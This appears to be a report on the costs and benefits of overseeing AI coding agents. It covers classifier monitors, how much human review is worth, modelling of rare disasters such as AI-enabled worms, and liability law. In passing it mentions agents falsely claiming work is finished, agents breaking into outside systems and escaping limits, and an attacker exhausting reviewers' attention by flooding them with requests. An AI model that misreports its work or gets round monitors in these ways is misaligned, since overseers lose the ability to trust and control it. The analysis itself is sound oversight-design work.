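The 83% catch rate that Anthropic measured on 52 real overreaching actions is a better guide to agents' own mistakes than the 89% from planted commands. Checking a call could cost less than assumed, since Anthropic said in August that it planned to extend free use of the classifier to its enterprise plan and to developers who pay by usage.

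If one call in 110,000 causes harm, each harm costs $20,000 on average and the classifier catches 83% of them, the company can expect to lose about $181,000 a month without the classifier, which would prevent about $150,000 of that. If the average loss is only $2,000, the classifier would prevent about $15,000 a month, still several times its cost. Careful review would then prevent only about $1,700 and wouldn't be worthwhile. The evidence supports buying the classifier but isn't enough to decide whether to add careful review.

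Tang and colleagues' data also show a cost that neither safeguard addresses. About 12,000 episodes per million calls only waste effort or reduce trust. If each takes five minutes of a programmer's time, they cost the company $100,000 a month, more than half as much as the serious harms. Most involve misunderstood requests, ignored instructions or false claims that the work is finished, and a classifier that blocks dangerous commands would stop few of them.

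### How much should people review?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a formula for the share of an agent's actions that people should review:

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *T* is the expected cost per action and *a* is the share of actions that run without human review. Reviewing one action costs *c*, and *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. That harm grows when other actions also go unreviewed, because nobody stops an error from spreading, and *β* measures how much it grows. In the book's example, a purchasing agent misled by a seller's web page places 40 overpriced orders before the monthly review.

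If *β* is zero, the company should review everything when harm costs more than review (*h* > *c*) and nothing when it costs less. If *β* is positive, each additional unreviewed action adds more harm than the one before, so the best choice can lie in between. The cost is lowest where one more unreviewed action saves exactly as much review as it adds in harm:

*a*\* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*)

If this comes out above 1, the company should review nothing, and if it comes out below 0, it should review everything.

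The book sets *β* at 1.5 and gives 0.78 as the best share of unreviewed actions for a low-stakes agent whose expected harm, *h*, is a third of the cost of review, *c*. But an *h* of exactly one third of *c* gives 0.67, and 0.78 requires *h* to be 0.3*c*. For a medium-stakes agent, with *h* at 0.8*c*, the best share is 0.08.

The slip makes little practical difference because the cost is nearly flat around its lowest point. Suppose a review costs $1 and the expected harm is 30 cents. Reviewing everything costs $1 per action, and reviewing nothing costs 75 cents. The cost is 73 cents at the best share of 0.78 and about 73 cents at 0.67. For this agent, using the best share saves only 2 cents compared with no review.

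A more serious problem is that the formula assumes reviewed actions do no harm. For the company with a million calls, quick approval costs 14 cents per call and the expected harm is 20 cents per call, so with *β* at zero the formula favors requiring programmers to approve every call. But approval prevents only 13.6% of the loss, so the company would pay $138,900 for approvals and still suffer $172,800 of harm. The total is $311,700, far more than the $200,000 it would lose with no safeguard.

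Nobody has measured *β* either. The book describes its formula as a conceptual model with illustrative values. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes a similar assumption about authority instead of review. It gives each agent one of five levels of authority, from 0 to 4, and assumes that the risk of an incident rises with the square of the level, so an agent at level 4 carries 16 times the risk of one at level 1. Both models plausibly assume that risk grows faster than autonomy, but neither provides evidence of how much faster.

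The formula also uses one average harm for all actions, so it can be used to suggest reviewing a fifth of them but not to choose which fifth. The book acknowledges this and recommends a separate level of autonomy for each class of action, with none where the law requires a person to decide. Dividing the company's calls by risk makes the answer much clearer. After the classifier has run, the riskiest 1,000 calls carry an expected loss of $19.80 each. Careful review would cost $8.33 per call and prevent $11.88 of that loss. The other 999,000 calls carry an expected loss of about a fifth of a cent each, which doesn't justify even a second of review.

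### Concentrating the expense

A safeguard that costs 100 times as much as an ordinary action would be ruinous if a company used it on every action. If the company uses it on only 0.1% of actions, its average cost per action rises by about 10%, because 0.001 × 100 is 0.1. The safeguard could be a long human review, several independent AI checkers, or a slower model that the company trusts more. The common objection that competitors without costly safety measures will offer lower prices is much weaker against a 10% overhead than against a hundredfold one.

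The saving depends on sending only a small share of actions to careful review. Reviewing 1% of actions this way would double the average cost. The cost model in *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) accounts for this by applying the higher cost of a human decision only to the steps that go to a person, and it adds a penalty for errors in the rest. By that method, the classifier and careful review together cost the company about $10,500 a month, or just over a cent per call.

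Checking every kind of agent call at the same rate is likely to mean too much checking for some tasks and too little for others. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes under-delegation, where an expensive engineer does repetitive work that an agent could do safely, and over-delegation, where an agent takes on work that is hard to verify or could do widespread damage. A company that has people check one call in five, whatever the call does, will make both mistakes.

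Concentrating review is also close to official advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends choosing where to require human decisions based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing the requirement once an agent has proved reliable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions but keep human review for irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones.

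Irreversibility alone is too broad a criterion for choosing which calls this company should review. About 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible, according to Cosmic's summary of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). At that rate, the company's agents would make 8,000 irreversible calls each month. Reviewing each one for five minutes would cost $66,700, three times the loss that remains after the classifier. The company can afford to review only about one in eight of them.

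### Recognising the risky calls in advance

Concentrating review is worthwhile only if the company can find the dangerous calls before they run. If it chose its 1,000 calls at random, they would account for about $22 of the remaining loss instead of $19,800. If it chose fairly well and they accounted for half the loss, careful review would prevent $6,600 of loss, which is less than the review would cost. Reviewing more calls doesn't solve the problem, because reviewing 2,000 to find the same harms would cost $16,700.

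The classifier makes the selection harder because it has already blocked most of the calls that look dangerous. The harmful calls that remain are mainly those that look safe to a language model, so a similar model asked to rank the unblocked calls by risk may make the same mistakes.

Real incidents suggest that many harmful actions look ordinary. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) examined 199 incidents involving AI agents. Of these, 72 caused harm outside a test, and most of the others were researchers' demonstrations. The danger often came from something routine, such as the path to a live system, a long inbox or an amount in the wrong unit. In 25 incidents the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder, recipient or sum, and the same command could have been harmless with a different target.

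*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 547 confirmed failures that users reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The most serious failures happened during ordinary tasks, not deliberate misuse. Both studies show that a company can't find most of its serious harms by looking for suspicious requests. Neither study counts the ordinary tasks that went well, so we can't tell from them how dangerous a routine task is.

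The systems a call can affect may be a better guide to whether it needs human review than how the call looks. Of the 11 hard-to-reverse harms that Tang and colleagues found, nine affected the wider project or something outside it, such as a live service, and only one was confined to the code the agent was working on. About three quarters of the easily reversed damage stayed in that code. Eleven cases are too few for a firm rule, but they support sending calls that touch shared or live systems to a person, even if the classifier doesn't flag them.

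A company can go further and restrict dangerous actions to a few controlled routes. Businesses already do this with money by letting only a few employees make payments from the company's account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website whose agents can't publish a page or write to the live database. They submit all their work as proposed changes for a person to review. Nobody has to guess which of the agents' commands might damage the live site, because none of them can reach it directly. If the company with a million calls did the same for its live systems, it would review only the calls that proposed changes to them. However, even if every other assumption held, five-minute reviews would be worth their cost only if there were fewer than about 1,400 such calls a month.

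There is also no agreed standard for which actions count as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that reviewers disagree about this and that each request uses up some of their limited attention. In his model, an attacker can exploit that limit by flooding reviewers with requests. If the company can review 1,000 calls a month, an attacker who controls an agent could use up all of them with harmless calls that look risky. Turan says this modelling result still needs a study with real people.

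Even with a good selection of calls, reviewing is dull work. The classifier misses about one harmful call a month, so reviewers would find roughly one among 1,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that skimming is then a rational choice, because the consequences of a missed error feel remote. Huang and colleagues model the same conflict between worker and employer, and in their model a small change in how well workers can spot errors may lead them to stop checking altogether. For the company, a five-minute review takes $8.33 of time and prevents an average loss of $11.88. If the reviewer feels only a tenth of that benefit, about $1.19, they have little reason to spend the full five minutes, especially with other work waiting.

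*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes limiting each reviewer's workload and planting known errors in the queue. At this company, planting 20 errors a month would raise the number of harmful-looking cases from about one to 21 and add $167 to the cost of review. It would also let the company measure the share of errors reviewers catch, instead of assuming it is 60%. If reviewers caught only 20 of the 60 errors planted over three months, the company would have good reason to think its careful review cost more than it saved.

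## How should rare and very large losses be counted?

Suppose the company whose agents make a million tool calls a month also faces a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that an agent sets off a disaster, such as a computer worm that spreads worldwide. If the disaster would cost everyone affected a total of $100 billion, this risk adds $10 million a year to the expected loss, about four times the $2.4 million from ordinary harms. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the risk adds $100 million a year, so the estimate was $90 million too low. Underestimating the ordinary harms tenfold would make it only $21.6 million too low.

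An error of that size can reverse a decision. Adding quick approval to the classifier costs the company about $1.65 million a year more than it saves on ordinary harms. Suppose it also cuts the chance of the disaster by 5%.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected loss per year | Loss prevented by a 5% cut | Net benefit of quick approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $50,000 | −$1.60 million |
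| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $500,000 | −$1.15 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $5 million | $3.35 million |

Quick approval breaks even when the yearly chance of a disaster is about 1 in 3,000. The company can't tell from its own records whether its actual chance is higher or lower, because even ten years without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance is below about 26%.

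### Breaking a disaster into steps

When there is no record of an event, analysts can break it into parts that are easier to estimate. Suppose 20 criminal groups each attack five companies a year. To succeed, a group has to break in (a 50% chance), then spread through the network (20%), then encrypt the files before anyone stops it (20%). Each attack therefore has a 2% chance of success. If a success costs the victim $3 million, the 100 attacks cause an expected loss of $6 million a year.

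In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turned this approach into a six-step method for the research organisation SaferAI:

1. Choose a few scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage.
3. Estimate each factor without AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on hacking tests.
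5. Ask experts how each factor would change if an AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For each factor, the experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. A computer then draws a value for every factor from those ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Simply multiplying the best guesses can badly understate a lopsided risk. If an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 1-in-10 chance of costing $50 million, the best guess is $1 million, but the average is $5.9 million.

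Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts made two rounds of estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, with a discussion in between. That scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers had a language model play five different experts for the other eight scenarios.

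The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened these gaps, and the experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

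In a more encouraging test of the method, the researchers gave an expert reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This shows that an expert can spot some bad estimates, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

The method is weakest for the rarest and largest losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes, so the ranges probably underestimate the total when a few huge losses dominate it. They recommend modelling those losses separately.

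### The worm study

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), published by GovAI, models the losses from worms that destroy or encrypt data as they spread between computers. It estimates that the two best-known cases, both in 2017, cost about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya), and that worse versions could have cost around $100 billion.

Both worms relied on what the study calls "elite exploits", attack tools that spread without anyone clicking, take deep control of a computer, and work on widely used software. The US National Security Agency had developed the ones behind WannaCry and NotPetya, and someone leaked them. Halstead and Righetti concluded that developing such a tool is by far the hardest part of making a worm. They therefore asked what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop one in three months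 of full-time work.

Their model divides attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that the attackers are able to launch a worm by the chance that at least one of them is willing. If the result for class *i* is *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one attack in a year is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

If the five chances were 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, the combined chance would be about 11.5%. With damage of $10 billion per attack, the expected loss would be $1.15 billion a year. The study counts only the first major attack because that attack could lead to better defences or to imitators.

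Halstead and Righetti used their own estimates, then surveyed security experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first round in mid-2025, but only four experts answered the second. The model implies that the new capability would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm. Within each group, the top of the 90% range is 10 to 100 times the bottom.

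The survey also asked about the overall risk directly. The table gives the median answers for 2026.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, with the new capability | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over the chance without it | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all worms, without the new capability | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all worms, with the new capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

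Halstead and Righetti find the $10–15 billion figures implausible, since data-damaging worms caused only around $1 billion of damage a year between 2009 and 2025. The extreme end of the range probably explains much of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $950 million and $9.5 billion to the expected loss. The same expert gave a 20% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion, which adds at most $200 million.

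Even these rough numbers are enough to settle some decisions. If restricting access to a model prevented half of an extra $1–10 billion in losses a year, the restriction would be worth $500 million to $5 billion a year. A restriction that costs $50 million a year would be justified anywhere in that range, but one that costs $2 billion a year would be justified only if it prevented more than $2 billion in losses. The median respondent in each group thought that safeguards would reduce the risk, but estimates of how much varied widely.

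The survey also predates the models that made the question urgent. The median expert expected AI to reach this capability in 2031. By mid-2026, Halstead and Righetti found it hard to rule out that a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos would already reach it if anyone could download the model without safeguards.

Both studies are about people who use AI to attack others. To estimate the risk from its own agents, the company would need to model a different chain of events, in which an agent escapes its limits, finds a way into other systems, spreads, and continues until the damage is done. Analysts of criminal attacks can start from the rate of attacks on companies before AI, but there is no such rate for agents that escape.

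### What nuclear safety gained from modelling

Nuclear power is the main precedent for modelling disasters that have hardly ever happened. Regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In the 1960s, experts recognised that a melting core could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue that a meltdown was very unlikely. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was the first large attempt to calculate that probability.

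Critics attacked the numbers in the Reactor Safety Study, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew part of its support. The critics could challenge the numbers only because the study had set out its assumptions. The study had also found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that had worried designers most. In March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

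Estimating a risk by multiplying its parts may help AI analysts less than it helped nuclear engineers, who could count how often pumps and valves failed. AI analysts have to guess almost every input. Multiplying ten guesses may be no more accurate than asking an expert to estimate the total, and it may be less accurate if the model leaves out something the expert would have considered. For example, the model might ignore that more criminals may join in once an attack becomes profitable, or that victims may spend more on defence after the first losses.

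Some researchers ask people to estimate the total risk of a very large loss. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how particular AI capabilities would change that risk.

The worm study suggests that direct answers are not very stable either. Without the new capability, the probability experts gave for a $10 billion worm implied an expected loss of $2.4 billion a year, but their answers about total damage implied $15 billion. For superforecasters, the figures were $990 million and $10 billion. The questions differed, since the larger figures include every worm and the most extreme losses, but a gap of six to ten times is still a reason not to rely on a single question.

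Modelling probably adds little accuracy to the total when nearly all the inputs are guesses. It is more useful for showing where people disagree. In the worm study, the groups arrived at similar totals but disagreed about how willing states would be to launch a worm and how capable mid-level attackers were. Researchers can look for evidence on those two questions. They wouldn't know to do so if they had only people's total damage estimates, such as $2 billion and $10 billion.

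### When the model itself may be wrong

A very small probability is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance *if the argument is sound*. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an arithmetic mistake. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

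P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in a billion per year, for an expected annual loss of $100. Suppose also that one such analysis in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and that the annual chance of disaster in those cases is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 10 million to the annual chance of disaster, a hundred times the reported risk, and raises the expected loss to about $10,100. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change this total.

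Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people had feared it could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something relevant is far greater than that. The 10⁻⁴⁰ figure therefore adds almost nothing to the case for the collider's safety, although the risk could still be tiny even if the argument behind the figure were flawed.

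The same problem arises when a company multiplies miss rates as if its safeguards failed independently. By that method, three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 would together miss only one in a billion. But if there is a 1% chance that all three miss exactly the same actions, the combined miss rate is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times higher. Improving each safeguard's miss rate to 1 in 2,000 would only halve that combined rate.

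### Can the expected loss be infinite?

Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 billion, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 billion. Each adds $10 million to the expected loss. If the pattern continues, each further tenfold larger loss adds another $10 million, so the total depends on where the analyst stops counting. If each tenfold larger loss were instead 100 times less likely, the total would never exceed about $11.1 million. Distributions in which extreme outcomes remain fairly likely are called heavy-tailed.

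Losses in dollars are limited by the world's wealth, but the economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the expected loss of welfare can still be unlimited. He used the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. Its value is proportional to *C*^(−η), where *C* is people's consumption and η sets how quickly the value rises as consumption falls. When η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. As consumption approaches zero, this value rises without limit.

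The heavy tail comes from not knowing how widely outcomes vary. If outcomes followed a bell curve with a known spread, extremes would become unlikely quickly enough to keep the expected value finite. With limited data, analysts must allow for a much larger spread than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a curve on which the probability of extreme losses falls too slowly to offset the rising value of a dollar. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst case.

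Weitzman avoided an infinite result by assuming a minimum level of consumption, linked to the value people place on their lives. The result then depends heavily on that minimum.

Other economists replied that the result depends on his assumptions. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), William Nordhaus argued that it holds only under limited conditions, including a heavy enough tail and a value of consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck showed that if this value has a ceiling, the infinity disappears, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one.

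These replies are right about the infinite expected loss, but they don't make the estimate reliable. With η at 2, lowering the minimum from 1% of today's consumption to 0.1% makes an extra dollar in the worst case worth 100 times as much, and no data can show which minimum is correct. An analyst who gets a huge expected loss from a model like this should check how much of it comes from the most extreme outcomes.

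A related objection is called "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities count, anyone could demand any precaution by claiming that the alternative is bad enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for AI as a whole, or for a worm that experts give a 41% chance, but it is less convincing for a single company's agents, whose share of the risk may well be tiny.

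### How much should a country spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones values the risk that AI kills everyone by using the price people already put on small risks to their own lives. This avoids counting extinction as an infinite loss. US agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, based largely on the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per person (about $86,000). If the risk is spread over 20 years, removing it is worth $5,000 per person each year, or nearly 6% of output.

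Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He also builds a model in which spending reduces the risk, with diminishing returns. Under most of the assumptions he tries, the optimal spending is at least 1% of output a year, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

The $5,000 limit assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. If it could remove only a tenth of the risk, the limit would fall to $500 per person a year, or 0.6% of output. If the risk were also 0.1% instead of 1%, the limit would be $50. Nobody has measured the size of the risk or how much of it the money could remove. The value of a statistical life is also less certain here than in its usual applications, because it is estimated from the choices of people who accept much smaller risks that don't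 threaten everyone at once.

Still, Jones's calculation is hard to dismiss over a single doubtful input. Even at $50 a person, a country of 340 million should be willing to spend $17 billion a year. But this is a budget for a whole country, and it doesn't show whether a particular monitor or sandbox would reduce the risk.

### Fixed limits

Some industries set a maximum probability for a disaster instead of weighing its cost against the cost of preventing it. According to Murray and colleagues, US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

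With a limit, the regulator doesn't have to put a price on a plane crash, and the same rule applies to a rich airline and a struggling one. A company can't avoid a safeguard by claiming that its product is especially valuable. Everyone also knows in advance what a safe system has to achieve.

A limit doesn't solve the problem that Ord and colleagues describe, because the regulator still needs a believable estimate of a very small probability. Aircraft makers can base an estimate on tests of parts and on years of flights by many planes of the same design, but AI developers change their models every few months. Without good estimates of risk, developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping a novice build a weapon, and add safeguards when a model reaches one.

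Limits also don't take cost into account. Suppose the limit on a disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year. A company with a risk of 1.1 in 10,000 would have to make a change even if it cost $1 billion, while one with a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 could refuse a change that cost $100 and halved the risk. The unit also matters, because if AI agents worked a billion hours a year, a limit of one disaster per billion hours would allow one every year.

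### The British rule

British law requires employers to take a safety measure even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel wall, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and courts interpret those words in the same way.

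The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the law, has not set a fixed ratio, but its guidance mentions factors from 2 to 10, with higher factors for greater risks. If the company with a million calls loses an average of $2,000 per harm, careful review costs $8,300 a month and prevents about $1,700 in losses, a ratio of 4.9. The British rule would require careful review at a factor of 10 but not at 3. Adding quick approval to the classifier costs about 126 times what it saves on ordinary harms, so the company could refuse it at either factor unless quick approval also reduced the risk of a disaster.

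The rule suits rare disasters better than an ordinary comparison does because it favors safety when the odds are uncertain. At a factor of 10, a company that estimates the probability of a disaster at a tenth of its true value will still buy every safeguard that is worth its cost. A factor of 10 is not enough, though, if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The company will also buy some safeguards that aren't worth their cost, with money that could have prevented more harm elsewhere. The rule is also less predictable than a fixed limit, since a company may not learn what counts as "gross" until a regulator or court disagrees with it.

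Britain combines the rule with limits. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is usually unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. It treats risks below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the employer must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This avoids the worst fault of a limit used alone, because a company that has met the limit must still make the $100 change that would halve its risk.

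## Who pays for the safeguards, and who benefits?

A company may turn down a worthwhile safeguard if other people bear most of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 a year and prevents $30,000 of harm to the company and $100,000 of harm to outsiders, such as the owners of systems that the company's agents might break into. The company would lose $20,000 a year by buying it. But the safeguard prevents $130,000 of harm in total, so society is $80,000 a year worse off if the company declines. The outsiders' $100,000 is an externality, a cost that falls on people who didn't make the decision.

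To close the gap, someone has to make the safeguard worth another $20,000 to the company. Customers could pay more for a safer product, or a government could subsidise the safeguard or fine companies that don't have it. Courts could also make the company compensate outsiders, who would need to recover only a fifth of their losses for the company to break even on the safeguard.

Outsiders harmed by an AI agent may not recover their losses. Someone who loses $10 won't sue, even if 10,000 others lost the same amount. Others don't notice the harm, like the two organisations that didn't know about Claude's break-ins until Anthropic told them. The company responsible may also be too small to pay. Suppose a company with $20 million in assets runs agents that have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $1 million, but the company's share is at most $20,000 because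 it can't lose more than its assets.

### Liability and the Learned Hand rule

According to Lawfare, AI developers have a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm anyone they foreseeably put at risk, or that person's property, even without a contract. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists negligence and strict liability among the most common rules for deciding who must pay. Negligence requires the victim to prove that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm, while strict liability requires proof only that the defendant's actions caused it.

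The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have had someone on board.

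Hand wrote that the answer depends on the probability of the accident (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is careless if it skips a precaution and:

*B* < *PL*

In the earlier example, the burden is $50,000 and the expected loss to outsiders is $100,000, so the company is careless if it doesn't buy the safeguard. It will buy the safeguard if it expects to pay for the harm that would otherwise follow. This duty is weaker than the British one, under which an employer must sometimes spend several times what a safety measure saves.

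When a safeguard stops only part of the harm, the formula should compare its cost with the loss it prevents, not with the whole expected loss. For the company whose agents make a million tool calls a month, quick approval costs $138,900 and the expected loss is $200,000. Taken literally, the formula would require quick approval, although it prevents only $27,200 of that loss. The modern test for faulty products comes closer to the right comparison. As *Operational Agency* (2026) describes it, courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk.

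### When nobody knows the numbers

Hand applied his formula without figures, relying on the facts that the harbour was crowded, that tugs were constantly moving barges and that the attendant had been away for 21 hours without an excuse. Courts have little comparable experience with AI agents. For the company with a million calls, plausible inputs gave an expected loss of $1,000 to $100 million a month. Careful review is worth its cost only if that loss exceeds about $140,000, so two honest experts could disagree about whether skipping it was careless.

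The burden can be just as unclear. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumours that doctors can't see. Verifying the result would be nearly impossible for a doctor, a burden so large that skipping the check may not count as careless. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes a similar difficulty with ordinary software, where lawyers have struggled to define the standard of care.

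Htin also warns about hindsight. Suppose a $50,000 safeguard would prevent a $1 million loss that has a 1-in-100 chance of happening. The safeguard would prevent only $10,000 of expected loss, so the company is right not to buy it. If the loss then happens, that decision will look careless.

Victims face a further problem because the defendant must have been able to foresee the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that a developer can't predict which particular error a model will make, and a user can't predict which steps an agent will take. Some scholars reply that foreseeing this general kind of failure is enough. *Acting with AI* accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but argues that it doesn't show how to divide blame between developer and user.

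*Operational Agency* suggests using the AI system's own risk estimates as evidence of the probability and size of a loss. This could work for some errors in Claude Code's auto mode, where the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. It would work badly when an agent causes harm because its risk estimate was too low.

Htin would instead define the burden as the cost of following a recognised safety standard. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume negligence unless the developer showed that it had followed the standard. Companies would also have to report serious failures and near misses to a central database, which would improve estimates of the probability of harm. The proposal would make the duty much clearer. But a company can follow a standard fully and still have a monitor that misses most harm,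 so courts would also need evidence that the required safeguards work.

Voluntary standards may already matter in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that US judges compare a defendant's conduct with reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice. If leading developers publish effective and affordable safeguards, a victim could cite them against a company that had none.

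### Paying even when careful

Strict liability avoids much of the dispute over Hand's formula. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the law makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. A court still has to determine the cause and the damage, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely the harm was. The company makes that estimate when it decides what to spend on safeguards, and it usually knows more about its agents than a judge does.

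The main drawback of strict liability is that companies would have to pay for all the harm their agents cause, even though they can't charge for all the benefits. Suppose an agent earns its company $60,000, gives outsiders $200,000 of free benefits, and causes $100,000 of harm that no reasonable safeguard could prevent. Society gains $160,000 from the agent, but under strict liability the company would lose $40,000 and shut it down. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of such benefits. Under negligence, however, people harmed by a company that took reasonable care get no compensation.

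As a compromise, Ramakrishnan proposes that a victim could take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model behaved much as a criminal would, or clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect. That would help a company whose systems an agent had broken into, because the company wouldn't have to reconstruct the developer's safety decisions first.

Either form of liability can discourage developers from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own records. A company that expects to pay for whatever it finds has a reason to review and disclose less. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability isn't enough and that government or neutral experts need the power to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

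### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems and, Htin notes, that providers report serious incidents. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, which means many coding agents will fall outside these rules. Htin also cites a California proposal that would require AI systems in critical infrastructure to be monitored in real time and to get human approval before acting.

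Other rules change who has to prove what. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, if an AI system is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty showing how it caused the harm, the court must presume that it did unless the developer rebuts this. Texas protects developers from liability if they follow a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration has recommended similar protection to encourage safety audits, but its recommendation doesn't require anyone to do an audit.

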